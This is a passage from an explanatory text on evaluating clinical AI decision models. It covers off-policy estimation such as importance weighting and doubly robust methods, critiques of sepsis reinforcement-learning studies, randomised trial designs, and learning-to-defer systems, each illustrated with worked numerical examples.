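A fairer comparison must account for how often clinicians make each choice. Suppose that, for patients with certain findings, clinicians choose an action with probability *c* and the model would choose it with probability *m*. The action appears in the records in proportion to *c*, but an evaluator wants it in proportion to *m*. Weighting each patient who received the action by *m*/*c* corrects this, because *c* × *m*/*c* = *m*. If the model always recommends a single action, patients who received it get a weight of 1/*c* and all others get zero. This correction is called *importance weighting*, and a hospital can also use it when only some of its patients had a test.

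In the table, mildly ill patients had a 0.9 chance of going without the drug and severely ill patients a 0.1 chance. Dividing the deaths among untreated patients in each group by these chances gives 27/0.9 + 16/0.1 = 190 deaths, or 19% of the 1,000 patients. This equals the actual mortality, so the estimate is correct that withholding the drug changes nothing. The method works only because clinicians left 40 severely ill patients untreated. If they had treated all 400, averaging over the remaining untreated patients would give a mortality without the drug of 5%.

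For a series of decisions, the weights multiply. The probability of a whole course of treatment is the probability of each choice multiplied by the probability of each response by the patient. Given the same condition and treatment, the patient's responses are equally likely whoever made the choice, so they cancel when we divide the course's probability under the model by its probability under the clinicians. The weight that remains is

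(*m*₁/*c*₁) × (*m*₂/*c*₂) × … × (*m*ₜ/*c*ₜ), with one factor for each decision.

Suppose clinicians choose the model's action half the time at each of five steps. The chance of a match at every step is 1/32, so about 31 of 1,000 patients receive the treatment the model would have chosen throughout, and each has a weight of 32. If five of the 31 die, the estimated mortality is 16%, but the true figure could easily be from about 5% to 34%. One more death would raise the estimate by three percentage points.

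The number of matches falls quickly as treatment goes on. Patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data stayed for an average of 13 four-hour steps.

| Agreement at each step | Full matches per 1,000 patients, 5 steps | Full matches per 1,000 patients, 13 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 774 | 513 |
| 90% | 590 | 254 |
| 70% | 168 | 10 |
| 50% | 31 | 0.1 |

Unequal weights waste still more data. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. It is calculated by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For 31 patients with equal weights, it is 31. For 11 patients, one with a weight of 90 and ten with a weight of 1, it is 100² ÷ 8,110, or about 1.2, because one patient has 90% of the total weight.

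Evaluators also have to estimate *c*, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* stresses the importance of estimating it accurately. In the five-step example, an estimate of 0.4 when the true value is 0.5 raises each weight from 32 to 98. Most studies divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which cancels any error that is the same for every patient and keeps the answer within the possible range. When Gottesman and colleagues left out this step, their estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. But dividing by the total weight introduces some bias and can't correct errors that differ between patients.

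### Predicting the outcomes instead

*Fitted value estimates* use data even from patients whose treatment differed from what the policy would have chosen. An evaluator trains a second model to predict the outcome from a patient's condition and treatment, starting with the last decision. Suppose that, at this step, similar patients survive 80% of the time with the dose the policy would choose and 60% of the time with another. The evaluator values reaching that condition at 80%, even for a patient who received the other dose. That figure becomes the target for predictions one step earlier, and so on back to the start of treatment. The average predicted value at the start is the estimate for the policy.

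The method extrapolates from other patients and treatments, so it gives a steady answer even when few patients match, which makes it easy to overlook how little data there is. Gottesman and colleagues tried a related method that simulates each patient's course. On their scale, clinicians scored about 30. The simulation gave the learned policy about 70, even though a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 if patients stayed as long as before.

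A *doubly robust* estimate starts from such predictions and uses the weighted patients to correct them. In the five-step example, suppose the predicted mortality under the model is 15%. The predictions imply four deaths among the 31 patients who match, but five occur. The extra death has a weight of 32, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 32/1,000 = 18.2%. The full method makes a correction at every step. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome predictions or the clinicians' probabilities are right, but it may not if both are wrong.

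All these methods make the same two assumptions as the simpler corrections in earlier sections. The first is overlap, which here must hold at every step. The second, known as *no unmeasured confounding*, is that the records contain every important reason for clinicians' choices. A doubly robust estimate does not protect against missing information, because both of its parts use the same records.

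*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what can be missing from patient records. Its models consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given these drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. One reason is that some families had decided with the doctors to stop intensive treatment, and the data did not include those decisions. Without them, going without the drug can look like the cause of a death that the family and doctors already expected.

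### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for learning which series of actions gives the best eventual result. The team sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They estimated how each combination moved patients between groups over four hours, and computed which choices led to the best survival.

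The team trained the model on records from one hospital and tested it on 79,073 intensive care stays at 128 other hospitals. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100. Using importance weighting, they estimated the value of the clinicians' decisions at 56.9 and of the model's at 84.5. The second figure corresponds to mortality of roughly 8%, in a group where 16.4% actually died. They also reported that mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched the model's. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski and Celi from this team, had earlier warned that the same comparison was equally favourable to random doses.

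*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out an odd result in the AI Clinician paper. In most of the 500 versions of the model built for that paper, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues argue that the weighting ignores patients whose treatment differed from the model's advice. A model's score can therefore leave out the hardest cases if the model recommends something clinicians rarely do, whereas the clinicians' score includes every patient who died despite good care.

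In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug score came only from the healthiest patients, those who had received no drugs. They argued that the AI Clinician's score could not have the same fault, because the model recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the work used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

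The last objection is fair, but the defence of the score is weaker. A policy can be scored on unusual patients even if it doesn't withhold drugs. Gottesman and colleagues had tested a learned policy of the same general kind on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had treatment that matched the policy throughout. The matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

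Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 groups, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That rules out completely untried treatments in those groups, but at rates near 5% the weights still grow quickly over a series of decisions. If clinicians choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, a patient whose treatment matches the recommendations has a weight of 20 after one step and 400 after two. The team said the system would need testing in real time before it was ready for patients.

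### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. The team derived the rule from 3,608 of them and evaluated it on the rest, according to HealthManagement.org's summary of the paper.

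Lesnick, reviewing the study for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, but only 31% received it. The model would also have started the drug earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the model had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die, that odds ratio corresponds to about 26% dying. At least 56% of patients (87% minus 31%) did not get the treatment the model recommended, so the estimate depends heavily on the minority who did.

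Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study's size and its tests in several datasets, but note that it left out important influences on survival, including antibiotics, other vasopressors and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. The *E-value* measures how strong a missing influence would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio *R* above 1, it is *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)). When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so the odds ratio of 0.81 becomes a risk ratio of about 0.9. Because the formula requires a ratio above 1, we use the reciprocal, 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46.

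A missing factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it raised the risk of death 1.46-fold and was 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment differed from the model's advice. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives 1.27 for both figures. Late antibiotics could plausibly have an effect that large, so the study can't establish that following the rule saves lives.

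Murray and colleagues also question how the model was scored. It lost 20 points for a death but gained a point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, and repeated small gains could outweigh the penalty. Trials show that vasopressin-type drugs reduce the need for drugs like norepinephrine, so this scoring favours vasopressin even if it doesn't reduce deaths. Those points would count towards a value calculated from the scores, though not towards the odds ratio for death.

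*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade each patient's course from the discharge summary, so that a survivor with lasting complications scored lower than one who recovered well. Compared with policies trained on outcomes alone, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support but about the same mortality. A higher estimated value therefore means little unless the reader knows what the scoring rewards.

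The simple rules that OVISS tested the learned rule against were also weak comparisons. One started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a more realistic threshold. Without a comparison at that threshold, we don't know whether the learned rule is any better than starting vasopressin sooner. In trials of this class of drugs, patients who received them had 0.95 times the risk of death of those who didn't, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. That interval includes a benefit almost as large as the one in OVISS, but also no benefit. A randomised trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* directly compares starting vasopressin at low and high doses of norepinephrine.

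### A language model that recommends doses

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied these methods to a language model they trained to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 dose combinations. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome, preferring suggestions on which its two estimates roughly agree. The researchers can calculate the exact probability of every dose. Importance weighting requires these probabilities, which aren't available for ordinary written advice.

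The system was tested on 500 held-out patients. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for later outcomes. The doubly robust estimate for the system was 0.214 higher than for clinicians (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted value estimate | Effective sample size, of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated clinician behaviour | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
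| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Language model without training on clinicians' choices | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Small network imitating clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

If we ignore the discount, a gain of 0.214 would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only 15 per 100 died, so the policy would have to prevent most of those deaths. Pei and colleagues warn against interpreting their values as changes in mortality.

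Caution is necessary because the effective sample size was below 3 for every policy in the table that departed from estimated clinician behaviour, including the network that only imitated clinicians. It was this low because small differences in probability multiply over a patient's stay. The clinicians' effective sample size is 500 by definition, since their weights are all 1. For the language model with selection, one patient accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight by the end of treatment. The researchers also capped extreme weights at each step, and the cap affected 47% of this policy's steps.

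The two estimates of the value of random doses were far apart. One was −1.498, which is impossible on a scale that stops at −1, and the other was 0.395, not far below the clinicians' value. For the language model with selection, both estimates showed a gain, and Pei and colleagues give more credence to estimates that agree. This is reasonable, but the doubly robust estimate is built on the same fitted predictions, so the two are only partly independent. The fitted predictions alone give a gain of 0.118, and the remaining 0.096 of the doubly robust gain comes from corrections that depend on very few patients. The reported interval doesn't include the uncertainty from retraining the models.

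At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers blended each policy with local clinicians' behaviour to limit the weights. The gain shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random doses, blended in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as clinicians. Blending made the policies easier to evaluate, but so similar that the researchers could no longer use the records to tell good advice from bad.

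### Staying close to current practice

The further a policy departs from what clinicians did, the less evidence their records contain about its results. A very different policy may be much better or much worse than current practice, but the estimate will rest on a few unusual patients or on extrapolation. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend restricting models to actions that clinicians take fairly often. They also suggest offering doctors several reasonable options instead of one, which lets more patients count towards the estimate.

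*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The study found 19 groups in which clinicians had treated similar patients differently. Its model gives advice only in those groups and otherwise follows usual practice. The model's three versions, each trained towards a different goal, all had higher estimated values than the clinicians. Their effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

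Zhang and colleagues warn that such estimates do not guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe, and their own results include an example. In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended no treatment. The researchers suggest that doctors may have had no way to save these patients, so the model learned that treating them made little difference. The effective sample sizes were large and did not reveal this problem. The team found it by reading the recommendations, which was practical because there were only 19 groups.

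## Randomised trials of models that change decisions

A randomised trial assigns the model to patients or clinicians by chance, so the groups differ only by luck in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Unlike an estimate from old records, it therefore doesn't depend on knowing doctors' reasons for their choices. The control group shows what happens without the model.

In the earlier deterioration example, successful treatment made the model look useless. A trial would compare those 200 patients with 200 similar ones whose doctors never saw the predictions. About 20 patients would deteriorate in the first group and 50 in the second, so the benefit would be obvious. The trial doesn't require knowing the intended answer for each patient, and it doesn't penalise the model for departing from what past doctors did. But it measures only the average effect, so a model that helps some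 patients and harms as many others would seem to have no effect.

*How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* argues that no benchmark can replace randomised trials, but they are still rare. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a count of 1,048 real-world clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. Studies with weaker designs often report encouraging results. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 32 studies that reported patient outcomes after a hospital introduced a model. Outcomes improved in 22, but most of the studies were observational, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the improvement.

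### One model, two nausea studies

Some trials test whether a model makes decisions more accurate, and others test whether it helps patients. A model can change decisions as its designers hoped without helping patients, as happened at a Dutch hospital with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Kappen, Moons and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription*, randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation or to work as usual. They expected anaesthetists who saw a high risk to give more preventive drugs, which earlier trials had shown to work.

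The anaesthetists who saw the predictions gave about twice as much preventive treatment as the others and matched it more closely to the patient's risk, so the model would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only treatment decisions. But 41% of their patients had nausea, vomited or needed a rescue drug within 24 hours, compared with 43% in the control group (odds ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.1). Given the control group's 43%, that interval corresponds to rates of about 40% to 45%, which rules out anything close to the ten-point fall the researchers had planned for.

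The hospital then brought the model back with a recommended treatment next to each predicted risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 inpatients treated before and after this change. Higher-risk patients received an average of 0.5 more preventive drugs, and the odds ratio for nausea and vomiting was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83), which would lower a rate of 43% to about 31%.

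Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, conclude from the two studies that a recommendation affects practice and outcomes more than the risk alone. This is plausible, since anaesthetists said in interviews and a survey that it took effort to turn a percentage into a decision. But the second study wasn't randomised. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had also taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. The second study also covered only inpatients, while about a third of the patients in the first were outpatients. To settle the question, a hospital would have to randomly assign anaesthetists to see the risk either alone or with a recommendation.

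If the recommendation did make the difference, testing the predictions against recorded outcomes could not have shown it, because they would score the same with either display. A trial tests the predictions, the display, the doctors' responses and the drugs together, so a disappointing result is hard to explain. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the first trial failed because the predictions were too weak, the anaesthetists gave too few extra drugs or the drugs worked less well than expected.

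### Finding more breast cancers

A Swedish trial measured both how many cancers screening detected and how many appeared later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancers* are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

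| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row shows how well each method finds cancer. The last row is closer to what matters to patients, because it shows how many women later had a cancer that screening had missed. The published rates imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Chance affects both figures, but many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the follow-up period, or never. Early detection may help a woman whose cancer would have surfaced eventually, but it exposes her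 to unnecessary treatment if the cancer never would have.

The detection rate cannot separate these possibilities, because it is detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers. If AI had found the same 338 cancers but interval cancers had stayed at 93, the rate would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on any fall in interval cancers.

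The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening, which reduces radiologists' workload, does not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly achieved this. The result is a good reason to use AI to save radiologists' time, but it is weaker evidence that AI prevents later cancers.

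Showing a real 12% reduction would take a much larger trial. If the rates of a bad outcome in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For rates of 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, the formula gives about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had. Gommers and colleagues do not report deaths from breast cancer, which are rarer still and take longer to happen.

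### Keeping the model out of the control group

If the same doctor treats patients in both groups, control patients may benefit from what the doctor has learned from the model's predictions. This *contamination* makes the model look less useful than it is.

Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising doctors instead of patients, as the first nausea trial did, but they then need many more patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. If each doctor treats *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The nausea researchers assumed 175 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a factor of 18.4. They had calculated that randomising patients would require 295 per group, so randomising doctors required 5,430 per group. They still had to ask the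 anaesthetists who saw predictions not to discuss nausea with colleagues in the control group. Where clinicians work in teams, Kappen and colleagues consider it safer to randomise whole hospitals.

Another weakness of trials that randomise case by case is that clinicians' use of a model can change as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this. Suppose a model's yes-or-no advice is right 80% of the time. Clinicians agree with it 10 percentage points more often as soon as they see it, and another 20 points more often once they are used to seeing it in every case. If they follow right and wrong advice equally readily, each extra point of agreement changes 0.8% of decisions from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong, a net gain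 of 0.6 points. Showing the advice in every case would therefore raise the share of correct decisions by 18 points. But if a trial shows the advice in a random half of cases, and clinicians get only half as used to it, the measured improvement is 12 points.

A trial can also overstate the benefit of full use if clinicians tire of a model's mistakes and start ignoring it, because the trial shows them only half as much advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) simulates a related problem, in which judges respond differently when a model flags too many cases. In the simulation, changing the score threshold for flagging a case changed the model's measured effect on the judges' decisions.

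Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some clinicians to use the model throughout and some never to use it, while others start or stop on staggered dates. Comparing clinicians who have just stopped with those who never started would show whether using the model has weakened their own judgement. However, the design needs many clinicians. In one set of simulations, it needed about 175 to estimate the model's average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habit added 20 points of agreement, and about 3,700 when habit added only 5. Most single hospitals would do better to assign each clinician to one group for the whole trial, although they would learn nothing about lost skills.

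### Short trials when a model is introduced

A hospital that withholds a new model from a random group while introducing it, as suggested earlier, is running a short trial. If it decides after a few weeks or months whether everyone should have the model, it assumes that the important outcomes will appear within that time and that the effect will last. The first assumption holds for nausea in the first 24 hours after surgery, but not for cancers that appear up to two years after screening. The second may fail if clinicians' habits, the treatment or the model itself later changes, so a hospital that updates its model substantially may need to run the trial again.

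The cost of large trials is a serious objection, because there are far too many models to test each one this way. Kappen and colleagues advise first calculating whether a model could plausibly help, given its accuracy, the known effects of treatment and how clinicians are likely to respond. Hospitals can then drop models that fail this test. They can also save money by running trials with outcomes they already record.

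Another objection is that a trial withholds help from the control group. This objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the model helps, since those patients still get the usual care, and it grows stronger as evidence of benefit builds up. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site eventually gets the model, in random order. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a 13-centre trial of this kind for LuAna, a system that helps general practitioners read chest X-rays. According to the protocol, the design is especially useful when people expect a tool to help and withholding it might be contentious. However, more sites have the tool in later months, so the analysis must separate its effect from anything else that changed over the same period.

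### Randomising only the disagreements

In most trials of a decision model, many patients would get the same treatment with or without it. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) notes that when two policies for allocating a scarce resource treat someone identically, the choice between them cannot affect that person's outcome. Such people still add random variation to the results. In *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011) describe trials of medical tests that avoid this problem by giving everyone both tests, then randomising and following up only the people whose results differ.

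To apply this to a model, a hospital would record the clinician's plan before running the model. If the two agreed, treatment would go ahead as usual. If they disagreed, chance would decide which to follow. Suppose they disagree in 5% of cases, and following the model in those cases cuts bad outcomes from 20% to 15%. If the risk is also 20% in all the other cases, the formula gives these sample sizes:

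| | Randomise everyone | Randomise only disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad outcomes, clinician's plan | 20% | 20% |
| Bad outcomes, model's advice | 19.75% | 15% |
| Patients per group | About 400,000 | About 900 |
| Total cases needed | About 800,000 | About 36,000 |

Randomising everyone dilutes the five-point benefit to a quarter of a point. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-twentieth as large takes roughly 400 times as many patients. The increase is smaller if the cases on which model and clinician agree are low-risk, because those cases add less random variation. With a 2% risk in those cases, randomising everyone would take about 68,000 patients per group.

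Both designs also need more patients if clinicians don't always follow the assigned plan. If they reject the model's advice half the time in the second design, the benefit shrinks to 2.5 points and the trial needs about 3,800 patients per group instead of 900. Planners rarely know such rates in advance. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* presents a way to adjust the size of this kind of trial while it runs.

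Randomising only disagreements shows whether the model's advice is better than the clinician's plan where the two differ. It doesn't detect cases in which both are wrong in the same way, and neither does a review of only the disagreements between a model and its labels. It also doesn't measure how seeing the model's output every day affects clinicians. They might order fewer tests because the model agrees with them, lose time reading the output, or stop forming their own view first. The overall benefit in the example is a quarter of a point only if none of these changes affects patients.

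*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises practical objections to randomising patients whose two assessments conflict. Staff would know about the conflict, which could affect how they treat the patient or whether they agree to take part, and patients who know about it may be reluctant to join. Patients with conflicting results may also differ from other patients, so the findings may not apply to everyone.

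An average over all the disagreements can also hide harm. The five-point benefit in the example could come from a 15-point benefit in half of the disagreements and a five-point harm in the other half. If the hospital knew which kind of case to suspect, it could follow the model only in the remaining cases. But detecting the harm reliably would take about 1,100 patients per group from the suspect half, and the trial would have only about 450 such patients per group.

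## Passing a case to a person

The trials in the previous section mostly tested models that advise clinicians. In some other systems, the model decides most cases alone and defers the rest to a person. Each patient still gets one decision, so the fair score for such a system is the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the model or the person.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with a rare disease and 100 with blurred scans. The model is right on 70 of the rare-disease cases and the doctor on 60. The model is right on 80 of the blurred scans and the doctor on 95.

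| Cases deferred | Right decisions, of 200 | Model's accuracy on the cases it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 150 | 75% |
| Rare cases | 140 | 80% |
| Blurred scans | 165 | 70% |

The model is less accurate on the rare cases, so a developer who looked only at the model would defer those. That would mean ten fewer correct decisions, because the doctor is even less accurate on them. Scoring the model only on the cases it keeps reverses the correct ranking of the three policies.

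The labels must also come from a source other than the doctor who receives the deferred cases. If that doctor's past decisions serve as the labels, the doctor is always right by definition, and deferring every case looks best.

### Learning to defer

In an older approach, rejection learning, a model receives a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, so it passes on the cases it is least sure about. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own decision, and calls the result *learning to defer*. In the paper's example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. The experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones was hard to obtain.

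Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + ℓₑₓₚ(*x*, *y*, *m*) · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

- *x* is the information the model has about a case, *y* is the correct answer and *m* is the expert's answer. The expert may know things that are not in *x*.
- *h*(*x*) is the model's answer, and *r*(*x*) is the deferral rule, which is 0 if the model decides and 1 if it defers.
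- ℓ is the cost of the model's answer and ℓₑₓₚ the cost of deferring. In the simplest version, each is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only the cost of whoever decides counts.
- E means the average over all cases.

If the clinic defers the blurred scans, the model makes 30 errors on the rare cases and the doctor makes 5 on the scans, so the loss is 35/200, or 0.175.

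When all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Developers can also add a penalty *c*(*x*) for the expert's time. On blurred scans, the doctor is 15 percentage points more accurate than the model, so deferring those scans is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each consultation is less than 0.15 of an error.

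A training algorithm can't easily minimise a count of errors, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. They give the model an extra output for "defer" alongside its possible answers, and convert all the outputs into shares that add up to 1. The substitute loss for a case is

−log(share for the correct answer) − log(share for "defer"),

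where the second term counts only if the expert was right. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability *a* and the expert with probability *e*. The loss is then lowest when the shares are *a*/(1 + *e*) for that answer and *e*/(1 + *e*) for "defer". For the blurred scans these are 0.41 and 0.49, so the system defers. For the rare cases they are 0.44 and 0.38, so the model decides.

A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn every kind of case, because it uses capacity on cases the expert will handle. Suppose that by neglecting blurred scans, the model would get 78 rare cases right instead of 70, but only 50 scans instead of 80. On its own, it would fall from 150 right decisions to 128. With the doctor reading the scans and getting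 95 right, the total would rise from 165 to 173.

Mozannar and Sontag's proof that their loss leads to the best rule assumes a model flexible enough to represent that rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early losses lack a guarantee for restricted models, so training may not find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even if the available models include one. It develops losses that have this guarantee.

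### Why "should defer" labels are not enough

A developer might try to turn deferral into an ordinary labelling task by marking past cases "defer" if the doctor was right and the model wrong, and "keep" otherwise. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that such labels can't determine the best rule. Their argument works with two hospitals that each have 300 cases, all of which look alike to the model:

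| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right, model wrong ("defer") | 100 | 100 |
| Both right ("keep") | 200 | 0 |
| Model right, doctor wrong ("keep") | 0 | 200 |
| Errors if the model defers everything | 0 | 200 |
| Errors if the model defers nothing | 100 | 100 |

Both hospitals have 100 "defer" labels and 200 "keep" labels, but hospital A should defer everything and hospital B nothing. At hospital A, the perfect policy matches only a third of the labels, while the policy that makes 100 errors matches two-thirds. (The paper says that using the other hospital's rule produces errors in two-thirds of cases at both hospitals. By its own definitions the figure for hospital A is one-third, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

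The "keep" label combines cases in which deferring makes no difference with cases in which it does harm. Charusaie and Samadi show that labelling the no-difference cases differently doesn't solve the problem. Developers need to record separately whether the model was right and whether the doctor was. If all errors count equally, the three labels "doctor better", "model better" and "no difference" would also be enough. The best rule then depends only on whether "doctor better" or "model better" is more common among similar cases.

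The same paper deals with limits on experts' time. When time is limited, the best rule defers a case only if the doctor's advantage exceeds a threshold, set high enough to keep deferrals within the limit. If the doctor in the first example has time for only 50 of the 100 blurred scans, and the model can't tell which would benefit most, the system should pick 50 at random. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without random choices is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

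### Measuring the effect of deferring

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) analyse deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the model would decide it correctly, and whether a person would. How much an evaluator can learn depends on whether the model's answers for the deferred cases are available.

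If they are, the evaluator knows both outcomes for every deferred case and can simply compare them. When the clinic defers its blurred scans, right decisions on those scans rise from 80 to 95, so the effect of deferring is 15 points. The gain for the whole system is

effect on deferred cases × share of cases deferred = 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points,

which matches the rise from 75% to 82.5% overall. Studies usually report only the overall gain, so a system that defers very few cases can look unimpressive even if those cases benefit greatly. Neither figure shows whether the system should defer more, because nobody knows what the doctor would have decided in the cases the model kept.

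Sometimes the model's answers for deferred cases are missing, for example because its owner won't show them to an outside auditor. The evaluator then never sees both the model's answer and a person's for the same case. But most systems defer a case when a score passes a threshold, and cases just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so the evaluator can compare those instead. If doctors are right in 84% of cases just above it and the model is right in 78% just below, deferring improves accuracy by about 6 points for cases near the threshold. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that the accuracy of both the doctors and the model would change smoothly across the threshold. The data can't confirm this assumption, though they can contradict it.

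The estimate applies only near the threshold, but it shows which way to move the threshold. A 6-point benefit suggests deferring slightly more cases. If the threshold already maximizes overall accuracy, the estimate should be close to zero, so a null result doesn't mean that deferral is useless. Hospitals can use the same method when they hand some of their doctors' cases to a model, since they don't know what the doctors would have decided.

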